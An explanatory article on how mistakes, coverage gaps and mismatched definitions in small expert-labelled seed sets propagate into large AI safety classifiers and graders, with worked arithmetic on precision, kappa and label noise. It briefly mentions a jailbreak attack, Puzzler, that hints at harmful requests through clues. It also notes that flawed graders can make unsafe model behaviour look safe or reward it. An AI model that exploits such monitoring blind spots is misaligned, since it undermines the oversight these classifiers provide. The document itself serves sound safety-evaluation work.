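# How errors in small expert-labelled sets spread into large-scale AI safety classifiers

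## What is a seed set, and how does it come to judge millions of documents?

A safety classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and scores how likely it is to contain something harmful, such as weapons-related biology, hate speech or a chatbot's reply that helps someone commit a crime. AI developers rely on these programs because there is too much text for people to read. Most safety classifiers learn from examples, which usually derive from a much smaller collection, called the seed set, that experts chose or labelled by hand. A seed set may hold a few hundred items or a few tens of thousands, while the resulting classifier may score hundreds of millions. The content that the developers want to find is called the target class.

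A fault in the seed set can therefore recur many times. Whether it does depends on the kind of fault and on where the seed set is used, which is often at more than one stage of the process.

### From a written definition to a running filter

The work begins with defining the target class. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. OpenAI split undesired content into five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), added subcategories for severity, and held regular sessions on borderline cases, since vague instructions leave annotators to rely on their own opinions. Two careful teams can still define the same class differently. The model card of Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a language model that checks prompts and replies, warns against simple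 comparisons between such models because each follows its own policy.

Someone then has to collect candidate examples and label them. The candidates can come from live traffic, public datasets or a language model prompted to write them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep weapons-related biology out of a language model's training data, starting from an existing expert collection. That collection was assembled for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and contained 24,453 papers on hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology. Labels of this kind are coarse, because a whole paper counts as hazardous if it is in the hazardous set, which includes the papers that the test's questions were based on.

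The next step is to add more examples. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that nearly all of theirs were scientific papers, although the same knowledge could appear in a lecture or an exam. They had one language model write three new versions of each hazardous paper, as lecture transcripts, exams or articles. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled about 75,000 web documents. A language model used this way, in place of human labellers, is called a model labeller. The training set grew to 198,184 documents, including 15,231 hazardous papers from the original collection.

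Sometimes experts use the seed set to decide when a labeller is good enough, rather than to train a model directly. In the workflow described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts label a small "golden set", and GPT-4 labels the same items without seeing their answers. The experts study the disagreements and clarify the policy until they are satisfied with it. GPT-4 can then label text in bulk to train a much smaller model. Anthropic has relied even more on the written definition. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Willison (2025) quotes its description of a method that uses explicit rules about permitted and restricted content to guide the production of artificial training examples.

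The model that does the final sorting is usually small, to keep costs down. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got their best test score from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a suitable prompt, but running it over a whole training corpus was too expensive, so they used a much smaller model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) cuts costs further. Llama Guard 3 8B labels text from public datasets, and a set of models small enough to run on an ordinary processor learn to imitate it.

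A trained classifier gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags items that score above a threshold the developers choose. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier removed about 2%.

In the fullest version of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, a keyword list screened the main corpus of some 410 million documents before the classifier ran. Any document with fewer than two listed terms passed without the classifier scoring it. About 92% of the corpus passed this way, leaving roughly 35 million documents for the classifier. The keywords also came from the 15,231 expert papers, and the team tuned the model labeller's prompt on held-back documents from the same collection. That one collection therefore shaped the keyword list, the labeller and the classifier, and supplied much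 of the test.

Developers can also use a finished filter in later projects. OpenAI reused an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content when it trained a model for public download, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Developers use such classifiers in three main ways. One is to filter pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a language model first learns. Misses leave dangerous material in that data, and false alarms remove useful text, especially chemistry and biology in the filters that Chen and colleagues tried. Some form of filtering is now ordinary practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated removal of sexual content and personal data, with detectors for individual harms still to come.

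A classifier can also flag a deployed model's outputs, or the requests that lead to them. A miss lets a harmful answer reach the user, while a false alarm can block a student's coursework in nuclear engineering, an example from Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

Developers also use classifiers to grade a model's behaviour in safety tests or during training. A classifier that misses unsafe behaviour makes the model look safe and, in training, may reward that behaviour. A false alarm lowers the score of a harmless reply. The grader is often a large model with a written rubric. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-5-Nano to decide whether replies break a policy, and uses human labels to check how often the model agrees with people.

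### Why the seed set stays small

Much depends on these examples, but expert time limits how many developers can collect. Few people can tell a dangerous virology protocol from a routine one, and those who can have other work. OpenAI notes that even ordinary moderation is slow and can distress the people who do it. The abstract of *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced the first model in Meta's series, describes the model's carefully gathered training set as "low in volume".

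Harmful content is also rare, so annotators find little of it by reading at random. Among user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At the second rate, annotators would need to read almost six million random prompts to find 1,000 examples. More recently, Anthropic had a model screen about 133 million of its contractors' chats for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

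Secrecy is also a problem when the subject is weapons. Anthropic built its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency. The agency had to keep some information classified, and the company had to protect its users' data, so they generated artificial test prompts from examples that the agency supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

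### The measures, in one example

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, of which 0.1% (the prevalence) are harmful. That makes 100,000 harmful documents and 99.9 million harmless ones. Suppose also that the classifier, at its chosen threshold, flags 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Its specificity, the share of harmless documents it doesn't flag, is then 99%.

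The classifier then flags 95,000 harmful documents and 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, is 95,000 out of 1,094,000, or 8.7%. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is this low, despite rates of 95% and 99%, because harmful documents are so rare. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. Even a prevalence of 0.1% is fairly generous. At the 0.017% that Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats, precision would be 1.6%.

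Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful. It is 99.0% here, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. For this reason, Google's guidance for developers advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but misses more harmful documents. For half of the flagged documents to be harmful at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to a little under 0.1%. Whether that is worth pursuing depends on how the classifier is used. Losing 1% of harmless text may be acceptable when filtering pretraining data, as long as the lost text isn't mostly biology. The same rate is a bigger problem for human review, because reviewers have to read more than ten harmless documents for every harmful one.

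### When the test shares the gap

All of these figures depend on the 95% being correct. Developers have to measure it, commonly by training the classifier on part of the seed set and testing it on the rest. When O'Brien and colleagues split their data, they kept all rewritten versions of a paper on the same side, so that the classifier could not score well by recognising a paper it had already seen. They also added web documents labelled by Llama. Anthropic used the prompts from its work with the nuclear agency both to train and to test its classifier, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Testing on held-back documents guards against memorisation, but it cannot show that a kind of document is missing from both sides of the split.

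Suppose a quarter of the harmful documents in the example are of a kind missing from the seed set, such as lecture transcripts, and the classifier catches only 10% of them. It flags 71,250 (95%) of the 75,000 harmful documents of familiar kinds, but only 2,500 of the 25,000 transcripts. Its true recall is therefore 73,750 out of 100,000, or 73.75%.

| | What the test implies | With the missing quarter |
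|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents flagged | 95,000 | 73,750 |
| Harmful documents that get through | 5,000 | 26,250 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| True recall | 95% | 73.75% |
| Recall on the held-back test | 95% | 95% |

The classifier misses more than five times as many harmful documents as the developers believe, but the reported score does not change. Precision barely changes either, so someone who checked only the flagged documents would have little reason to suspect a problem.

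### Wrong labels, missing content and wrong definitions

The missing transcripts are a coverage gap, meaning that the seed set has no examples, or almost none, of part of the target class. This differs from a labelling problem because every label in the set could be correct.

Labels can also be wrong. A random label error is equally likely whatever the example contains. For example, an expert might click the wrong button on one document in twenty, regardless of subject. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists momentary inattention and fatigue as typical causes. A systematic label error recurs on a recognisable kind of example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a labeller that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on particular styles of language.

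A systematic label error can produce the same numbers as a coverage gap, which is probably one reason people confuse them. Suppose the seed set does contain lecture transcripts, but the experts marked all the harmful ones as harmless because they looked like teaching material. The classifier learns to let them pass and catches perhaps 10% of the harmful ones. Because the same experts labelled the held-back test, each pass counts as correct there. Reported recall is again 95%, and 26,250 harmful documents again get through. The repair is different, because rechecking the existing labels could expose the mistake about transcripts, whereas with a coverage gap the set has no transcripts to recheck.

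More data does not fix every fault. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical cases. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. It improves when she adds more pictures of women, because her data had too few of them. Her colleague has a model that rates too few women as suitable for a job. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings used as a stand-in for actual suitability, and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

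The definition of the target class can also miss what is dangerous. Suppose the experts in the running example define harmful biology as published laboratory methods, but what an attacker mostly lacks is practical advice of a kind that never appears in journals. Even if the experts applied their definition without error to examples of every kind it covers, and the classifier reproduced their labels perfectly, the advice would stay in the corpus. A second group of experts using the same definition would confirm the labels. An audit sample, a set of documents drawn from the corpus with known probabilities and labelled to estimate the classifier's errors, would also miss the problem if the auditors used that definition.

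## Where do the mistakes in expert-labelled sets come from?

A definition can cover the right topics but leave borderline cases to the labeller's judgement. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) adapts an AI safety standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for a system in which language models debate whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy. One version of the adapted rules permits general information that anyone could find with a search engine, but forbids "uncommon knowledge". Two virologists could both accept that rule and still disagree about whether it permits a troubleshooting tip that appears only in the appendix of a methods paper.

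If each labeller decides alone how to label examples the guidelines don't cover, the errors scatter and look much like random label errors. If the team instead adopts an unwritten convention, such as treating anything in a published paper as common knowledge, the errors all run in one direction and the labellers agree with one another.

### Split opinions and missing context

Annotators sometimes disagree even when they apply the same written policy. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators apply the MLCommons policy to nine sets of chatbot replies, most of which came from attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The annotators were unanimous on every reply in two of the sets, but on only 64% of replies in the set from Puzzler, an attack that hints at a harmful request through clues. The final label was the majority verdict, which doesn't show whether the annotators all agreed or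 split two to one. A classifier trained on labels like these would therefore have no information about which ones were contested.

Labellers also make mistakes when they can't see the context that determines the correct label. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. Someone who sees the deletion but not the user's instructions would see nothing wrong. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) cites controlled studies in which ignoring the context led to wrong labels on about 5% of online posts.

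Language models used as labellers have the same weakness. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter for user prompts that the company Astroware AI trained in 46 languages, partly on translated English examples. A language model checked whether each harmful translation had kept its harmful intent. In a trial on Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and another automatic check had found accurate. Harmless translations did not go through this check, so keeping it would have left almost only harmless examples in Amharic, and the classifier could have learned to treat the language itself as a sign of safety. The team switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

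### What a keyword search leaves out

Because harmful text is rare, a team may search for it with keywords. For example, a team that wants recruitment posts by violent groups might search a forum for known slogans. The labellers may correctly label every post the search finds, but the set will have a coverage gap because the search misses posts that use newer slang instead.

Keywords cause a different problem when a team chooses harmless examples by taking documents that contain none of the listed terms. A news report about anthrax can't enter the set as a harmless example, because "anthrax" is a listed term. The word then appears only in harmful examples, so the classifier can score well by detecting the word. A harmful document that avoids the listed terms can also enter the set as harmless, because nobody reads it.

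XSTest, a public test, checks for this shortcut with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer. Astroware AI tried to prevent the shortcut during training. For each harmful subcategory in its written rules, it generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different intent.

Random sampling leaves gaps too, and their probability is easy to work out. Suppose one kind of content makes up 2% of the target class. Each randomly drawn positive (an example that belongs to the class) has a 98% chance of being something else. In general, for *n* positives:

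probability that a kind is absent = (1 − its share of the class)^*n*

If one kind of example makes up 2% of the target class, the chance that 100 randomly drawn positives include none of it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 50 positives, the chance is about 36%. Even with 100, there is a 40% chance of getting at most one example, which is little to learn from. Most target classes contain many small kinds. If ten kinds each make up 2% of the class, the chance that 100 positives miss at least one of them is about 77%.

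Shares of this size are realistic. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a language model to sort the prompts in a safety training set by type of harm. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the prompts, and child sexual abuse 0.9%. A random sample of 100 of those prompts would have a 12% chance of including none on malware or cyberattacks, and a 40% chance of including none on child sexual abuse. Yet malware and cyberattacks made up 11.8% of the prompts in the three public tests they used, so a type of harm that is rare in one collection can be much more common in the prompts a model later receives.

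A rare kind of harmful post is much more likely to be missing from the labelled set if the posts are chosen by keyword search. Suppose one kind makes up 2% of harmful posts and uses different words from the rest, so the search finds only 5% of it but 60% of the others. That kind then makes up 0.17% of the harmful posts that labellers see.

| Positives in the seed set | Chance that the 2% kind is absent, random draw | Chance that it is absent, keyword search |
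|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 92% |
| 100 | 13% | 84% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 43% |

To have a 95% chance of getting at least one example, the team would need 149 positives from a random draw or about 1,760 from the keyword search. Active learning can also start from a keyword-collected set, and it then begins with the same gap.

### Labels made for another question

A label that correctly answers the question its makers asked can still be wrong for a later use. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public dataset of prompts, each with two chatbot replies, and its preference label marks the safer of the two. The safer reply can still be unsafe, but it is easy to mistake "preferred" for "safe" because developers use such pairs to train chatbots to favour the preferred reply.

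Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge both replies in 43,452 pairs. It rated 82.2% of the preferred replies unsafe. In one pair, the user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. The preferred reply recommends hiding the plate in the boot, while the other only asks whether anything would help.

Kumar and colleagues' own counts suggest that few of the safety labels are inverted, though their paper describes the labels as effectively inverted. In an inverted pair, the preferred reply is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. GPT-4o-mini classified only 2.1% of the rejected replies as safe, and in most of those pairs the preferred reply was safe too. The number of pairs that survived the team's filter implies that about 0.3% were inverted. In about 82% of pairs, both replies were unsafe. The preference labels may well be right about which reply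 is safer, but they don't show whether that reply is safe enough.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) notes that PKU-SafeRLHF also labels each reply separately as safe or unsafe. The mistake therefore comes largely from choosing the wrong label column.

HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, has a different mismatch. Its rejected replies are often the less helpful ones, and GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of them safe. In one pair, the rejected reply is a refusal to give out a senator's home address. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in the two datasets.

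### What agreement between labellers measures

These percentages depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgements, so Kumar and colleagues compared those judgements with human ones. Two people labelled 200 chatbot replies without seeing the model's judgements, then resolved their differences to settle on one label for each reply.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: unsafe** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
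| **Model: safe** | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| **Total** | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The model and the people agreed on 186 of the 200 replies, or 93%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both had labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two labellers, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the people and the model each kept their overall rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Here the people labelled 56% of replies unsafe and the model labelled 50% unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

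The correction matters most when harmful items are rare. Suppose two labellers again agree on 93% of 200 items, but each calls only ten of them unsafe, and they agree on just three of those. Chance agreement is now 90.5%, and kappa falls to 0.26. In real data, Suleymanov and colleagues' annotators were unanimous on 92% of replies in one set, with a kappa of 0.527 (in a version for more than two labellers). In another set they were unanimous on only 80%, but kappa was 0.725. Kappa was probably lower in the first set because nearly all its replies drew the same verdict.

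Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. In 13 of the 14 disagreements in the table, the model labelled a reply safe that people considered unsafe. If it behaved the same way on PKU-SafeRLHF, the true share of unsafe preferred replies would be higher than 82.2%. This is only suggestive, because the 200 replies answered prompts from other collections.

A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right. The experts in the earlier example, who marked harmful lecture transcripts as harmless, could have agreed on every label. Experts who trained together or follow the same guidelines are especially likely to share such mistakes.

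Adding labellers averages out random errors, but it makes a misreading that most labellers share more likely to win the majority vote. If each labeller makes independent random errors on 10% of items, the majority verdict is wrong on 2.8% of items with three labellers and 0.9% with five. If each labeller instead has an 80% chance of misreading a harmful lecture transcript, the majority verdict is wrong on 90% of those transcripts with three labellers and 94% with five.

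Repeat labels also use up money that could have bought more examples, so a team has to choose partly between label errors and gaps in coverage. A team that can afford 300 judgements of harmful items might label 300 items once or 100 items three times. By the earlier formula, a kind of harmful item that makes up 2% of the class has a 0.2% chance of being missing from 300 random positives, but a 13% chance of being missing from 100.

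*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a large public collection of questions and chatbot answers that comes in two versions. In the smaller version, each of the 30,207 question-answer pairs has labels from one crowdworker. The larger version has 333,963 sets of labels for 99,734 different pairs, an average of 3.34 labellers per pair.

For a small seed set, one compromise is to label most items once and have several people label a random portion. The random portion shows how often labellers disagree, and the rest of the budget goes towards labelling a wider variety of items.

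### What relabelling audits have found

Several teams have rechecked public safety datasets, and some dispute a large share of the labels. The table includes ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and *ATBench* (2026), a test set of recorded actions by AI agents.

| Audit | What people reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Items where their system disagreed with the label | 14.67% of sampled BeaverTails labels changed, and 14.44% in ToxicChat |
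| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,420 of the classifier's apparent failures on English tests | Most apparent misses judged to be wrong labels in the tests |
| Avinash and colleagues | Samples of the changes that a model proposed | The model disputed 20.90% of 48,218 text labels and 20.33% of 17,004 image labels |
| Mo and colleagues | 12,327 items on which three models did not fully agree | The models' shared labels stood for the other 20,133 |
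| *ATBench* | Every item, with two reviewers each | Safe-or-unsafe verdict changed for 5 items |

Suleymanov and colleagues changed a label only if all three human auditors accepted their system's reasoning. The percentages of changed labels match 22 of 150 items in BeaverTails and 39 of 270 in ToxicChat, so they are shares of all the items sampled. The share must have been higher among the items that people reviewed.

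Suleymanov and colleagues point out that a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original labeller made a mistake. In BeaverTails, a harmful question with a harmless answer can count as safe, because the label covers the pair. In ToxicChat, the label may reflect what the user wrote, and some conversations contain no reply, so they can't break a rule about replies. Part of the 14% is therefore another case of labels made for a different question.

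The choice of items to review is a bigger difficulty. In both the CourtGuard and HaloGuard audits, people reviewed only items where the team's own system disagreed with the label. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 100 of which have wrong labels. The classifier agrees with 60 of the wrong labels and disagrees with the other 40. It also gets 60 of the 900 correctly labelled items wrong, so its reported accuracy is 90%. The team reviews the 100 disagreements and corrects 40 labels, which raises the reported accuracy to 94%. The true figure is 88%, because the audit missed the 60 wrong labels that the classifier agreed with, and those items still count as correct answers.

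The CourtGuard results fit this pattern. After the relabelling, one version of the system rose from 75% to 89% accuracy on BeaverTails and from 72% to 86% on ToxicChat. Each gain is about as large as the share of labels changed, as one would expect if nearly every change turned one of the system's errors into a correct answer. WildGuard, a rival classifier, gained 9 points on BeaverTails and 11 on ToxicChat.

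For HaloGuard, reviewers sorted the failures they checked into classifier errors, wrong labels and ambiguous cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected scores a conservative lower bound, since the team did not review every failure and left ambiguous cases as they were. That doesn't follow, because nobody reviewed the apparent successes, where wrong labels could have inflated the scores. The reviewers also judged each case by the company's own written rules, which the company had also used to produce the training data. A test label that followed a different but reasonable policy would therefore count as wrong.

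Avinash and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, examine every label and not just their own classifier's failures. About 97% of the changes it proposed to the text labels were from a violation to acceptable. The team suggests this is because many original labels came from keyword tagging, which would produce this kind of false alarm. But Gemini may be more lenient than the people who made the datasets. The team had also translated the labels of many datasets into its own four categories, which could have introduced errors. People checked only samples of the proposed changes, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

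How a team handles disputed labels also affects which errors remain. Avinash and colleagues kept the violation label on every image that already had one, including the 2,104 images that Gemini would have cleared. They also made spoken versions of nearly all the text items and copied the labels across, so errors left in the text labels appear again in the audio.

Mo and colleagues built the GuardZoo benchmark from nine existing datasets, including BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Three models from different companies labelled all 32,460 items, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed on the verdict or the type of harm. This is a sensible use of people's time, but agreement between models determined the labels for 62% of a benchmark described as human-annotated. If all three models misread a kind of item in the same way, no person checks those items.

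In the *ATBench* audit, by contrast, people reviewed every item. Two graduate students with research experience in agent safety checked each one, and a third resolved disagreements. They changed few safe/unsafe verdicts but corrected finer labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 unsafe items. A dataset can evidently be reliable on whether something is harmful but much less reliable on how. However, the reviewers saw the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to make corrections.

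None of these results is an estimate of how many labels in a dataset are wrong. To get one, people would have to relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or any model's predictions.

### Do experts label better than crowds?

Teams pay for experts on the assumption that they make fewer mistakes than crowdworkers, but the published agreement figures are a poor test of this. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. About 55% of answers were labelled unsafe, so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa roughly 0.63. The three CourtGuard annotators had a higher average kappa of 0.786, but it ranged from 0.475 to 1 depending on the set, and they labelled different material under a different policy. The gap between the two groups could therefore easily come from the items they labelled.

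A fair comparison would give both groups the same items and the same definition, then check their labels against a standard that neither group produced. Such a standard is hard to get, but using the experts' own labels instead would guarantee that the experts come out ahead.

Expertise probably matters most when a label depends on a technical fact. A crowdworker can't be expected to know whether a missing step would make a chemical synthesis fail. Labelling insults may instead require knowing how a particular community talks, and a highly qualified labeller who doesn't know a dialect can mistake ordinary speech for abuse.

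How a team consults its experts also affects how reliable their approval is. Suleymanov and colleagues asked a legal expert to review their system's verdicts and reasoning in 33 privacy and copyright cases, and reported agreement in 31 (93.9%). That is encouraging, but an expert may be more likely to agree with a verdict after reading an argument for it than after judging the case alone.

Where experts are scarce, a team can have crowdworkers label the easy cases and save the experts for the technical ones. It should still send the experts a random sample of the cases the crowdworkers found easy. Otherwise, when the crowdworkers all make the same mistake, no expert will see it.

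## When does a trained classifier correct its labellers' mistakes, and when does it copy them?

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Random label errors fall on unrelated documents, so a classifier with enough examples learns what the correctly labelled ones have in common. Systematic errors fall on documents that share some feature, and the classifier learns to repeat those errors just as readily.

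### Errors that fall at random

Suppose every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whatever the document contains, and let *r* be the classifier's true error rate. Its measured error is the share of documents on which it disagrees with the label. A disagreement happens when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − *e*)*r*, or when the label is wrong and the classifier is right, with probability *e*(1 − *r*). If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two labels. Adding the two:

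measured error = (1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this noise model in 1988. As long as *e* is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower measured error, so the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong, two classifiers with true errors of 2% and 6% will have measured errors of 11.6% and 14.8%.

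But label errors shrink the gap between them, here from 4 points to 3.2. With 40% of labels wrong, the gap would be 0.8 points, and a team would need many more labels to detect it. The number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

| Share of labels wrong | Labels needed, compared with clean ones | Clean labels that 2,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
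| 5% | 1.2 times | 1,620 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1,280 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 720 |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 320 |
| 40% | 25 times | 80 |

A team with millions of cheap labels can compensate for the wrong ones, but 2,000 expert labels may be too few to do so. Diochnos gives a formula for the number of examples that guarantees a good choice from a fixed list of candidate classifiers, provided one of them is perfect. To choose from 1,000 candidates and be 95% sure of a true error below 5%, a team would need about 8,500 clean labels, or 53,000 if 30% were wrong. These are worst-case figures and tighter bounds exist, so real projects can usually manage with fewer.

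Experiments show the same dependence on size. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues flipped labels in several standard datasets. On a simple two-dimensional problem, an ordinary classifier reached 88.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped, compared with 90.8% with none flipped. On the Heart dataset, which has only 270 examples, one of their noise-corrected methods reached 83% with 20% flipped but 57% with 40% flipped, about the same as the 56% it would have scored by always guessing the more common class.

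Having several people label each item doesn't avoid the extra labelling that noise requires. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares collecting one noisy label per item with cleaning each label by majority vote. The total number of labels grows by the same factor under both strategies, and majority vote does slightly worse. If errors are random, this is another reason to spend the budget on more items rather than on repeat labels.

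### Errors that depend on the true class

Labellers often err more in one direction. They may miss harmful documents far more often than they wrongly mark harmless ones, for instance. Let *a* be the share of harmful documents that they miss and *b* the share of harmless documents that they wrongly mark as harmful. Let *p* be the true probability that a document with a given content is harmful. It gets a harmful label if it is harmful and the labellers catch it, or if it is harmless and they mark it wrongly:

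observed probability = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

A classifier trained on plenty of these labels estimates the observed probability, because it never sees the true one. As Natarajan and colleagues prove, a threshold of 0.5 on its scores then acts at a different true probability:

true probability at the threshold = (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose the labellers miss 30% of harmful documents and never label a harmless one as harmful. A classifier trained on their labels gives a document with a 60% chance of being harmful a score of 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, that document passes, because the classifier flags only documents with more than a 71% chance of being harmful (0.5/0.7). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 corrects this completely. As long as the two error rates add up to less than one, the scores still rank documents correctly, and a team that doesn't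 know the rates can find a suitable threshold with a small set of carefully checked labels.

False "harmful" labels cause more trouble for filters with very low thresholds. If *b* is 0.02, even a certainly harmless document has an observed probability of 2%. A threshold of 0.0105, which O'Brien and colleagues used in their biology filter, would then flag everything. With *a* still at 0.3, the threshold would have to be about 0.027 to match the effect of 0.0105 with error-free labels.

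All this assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every document in a class, but some documents are harder to judge than others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the error rate vary from item to item. If each item's label is equally likely to flip in either direction, with a probability *f* below one half, a threshold of 0.5 stays correct. Any other threshold *t* has to become *t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*), which depends on the item. To flag documents at a true probability of 10%, the team would need a threshold of 0.14 where the labellers err 5% of the time and 0.34 where they err 30% of the time. No single threshold is correct for both, so a filter that uses a low threshold to avoid misses loses the guarantee.

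### When labellers always get one kind of document wrong

Now suppose the experts mark every harmful lecture transcript as harmless, and make no other mistakes. For transcripts, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the formula gives

observed probability = (1 − 1 − 0)*p* + 0 = 0

for every value of *p*. A transcript that explains how to enhance a virus has the same observed probability as one about medieval poetry. A threshold low enough to flag the first would also flag the second. More transcripts labelled by the same experts would only make the classifier more confident. Menon and colleagues state the general condition: where the two error rates for an item add up to one, the observed probability carries no information about the true one.

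The team can partly repair a milder version by lowering the classifier's threshold. If the experts miss 80% of harmful transcripts, even an unmistakably harmful one has only a 0.2 probability of being labelled harmful, so a threshold of 0.5 catches none of them. A threshold of 0.1 catches any transcript that is more likely harmful than not, but it also flags every other document whose true probability of being harmful is above 0.1, so the team has to accept more false alarms among those documents.

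Such errors can be damaging even when they are a small share of the data. Diochnos describes a case where one kind of item makes up 5% of the training examples. An adversary who replaces 4.8% of the examples can make that kind appear equally often with each label. Two rules that disagree only about that kind then fit the data equally well, and no amount of further data from the same source can show which is correct.

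Whether a classifier copies a systematic label error also depends on whether it can recognise the kind of document involved. Suppose experts miss every harmful transcript, and transcripts are a quarter of the harmful documents, but the classifier uses only words that appear equally in transcripts and papers. The errors then affect it as if the experts had missed a random 25% of harmful documents. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of harm of 0.67, and lowering the threshold to 0.375 corrects the error for both transcripts and papers. A crude classifier can therefore correct a mistake that a more capable one would copy. This is little help today, because language models can easily tell a lecture from a journal article.

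If the seed set has no lecture transcripts, the classifier has no wrong transcript labels to copy, and the effect of this coverage gap depends on how it extrapolates from the documents it was trained on. It might catch most harmful transcripts if it relies on pathogen names and laboratory steps, which also appear in lectures, but miss most of them if it relies on citations and abstracts, which lectures lack.

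The two problems also need different amounts of new data. Fifty correctly labelled harmful transcripts may largely fill a gap in the seed set. But if the set already contains 100 such transcripts mislabelled as harmless, adding the same fifty raises the share labelled harmful only to 50/150, or 33%, and the classifier still lets them pass at a threshold of 0.5. The team would have to correct the old labels or add more than 100 correctly labelled transcripts.

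### Errors along a chain of labellers

In many projects, the classifier learns from a model labeller rather than directly from people, and developers use people's labels to choose that model. For example, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the developers of the Swiss language model Apertus filtered the instructions used in its later training. Volunteers labelled a representative subset, and the developers used those labels to evaluate and calibrate several candidate classifiers. They chose one based on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and used it to label the complete dataset.

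One of the filters measured ideological sensitivity. The guidelines in the technical report, *Apertus* (2025), rate questions from 0, for those such as sums, to 3, for those where ideology would shape the core of the answer. They rate a question about the main causes of inflation as 1, on the grounds that people of different outlooks would broadly agree, though economists of rival schools might not. A model that follows the guidelines will repeat that judgement across the whole dataset, whether or not it is right.

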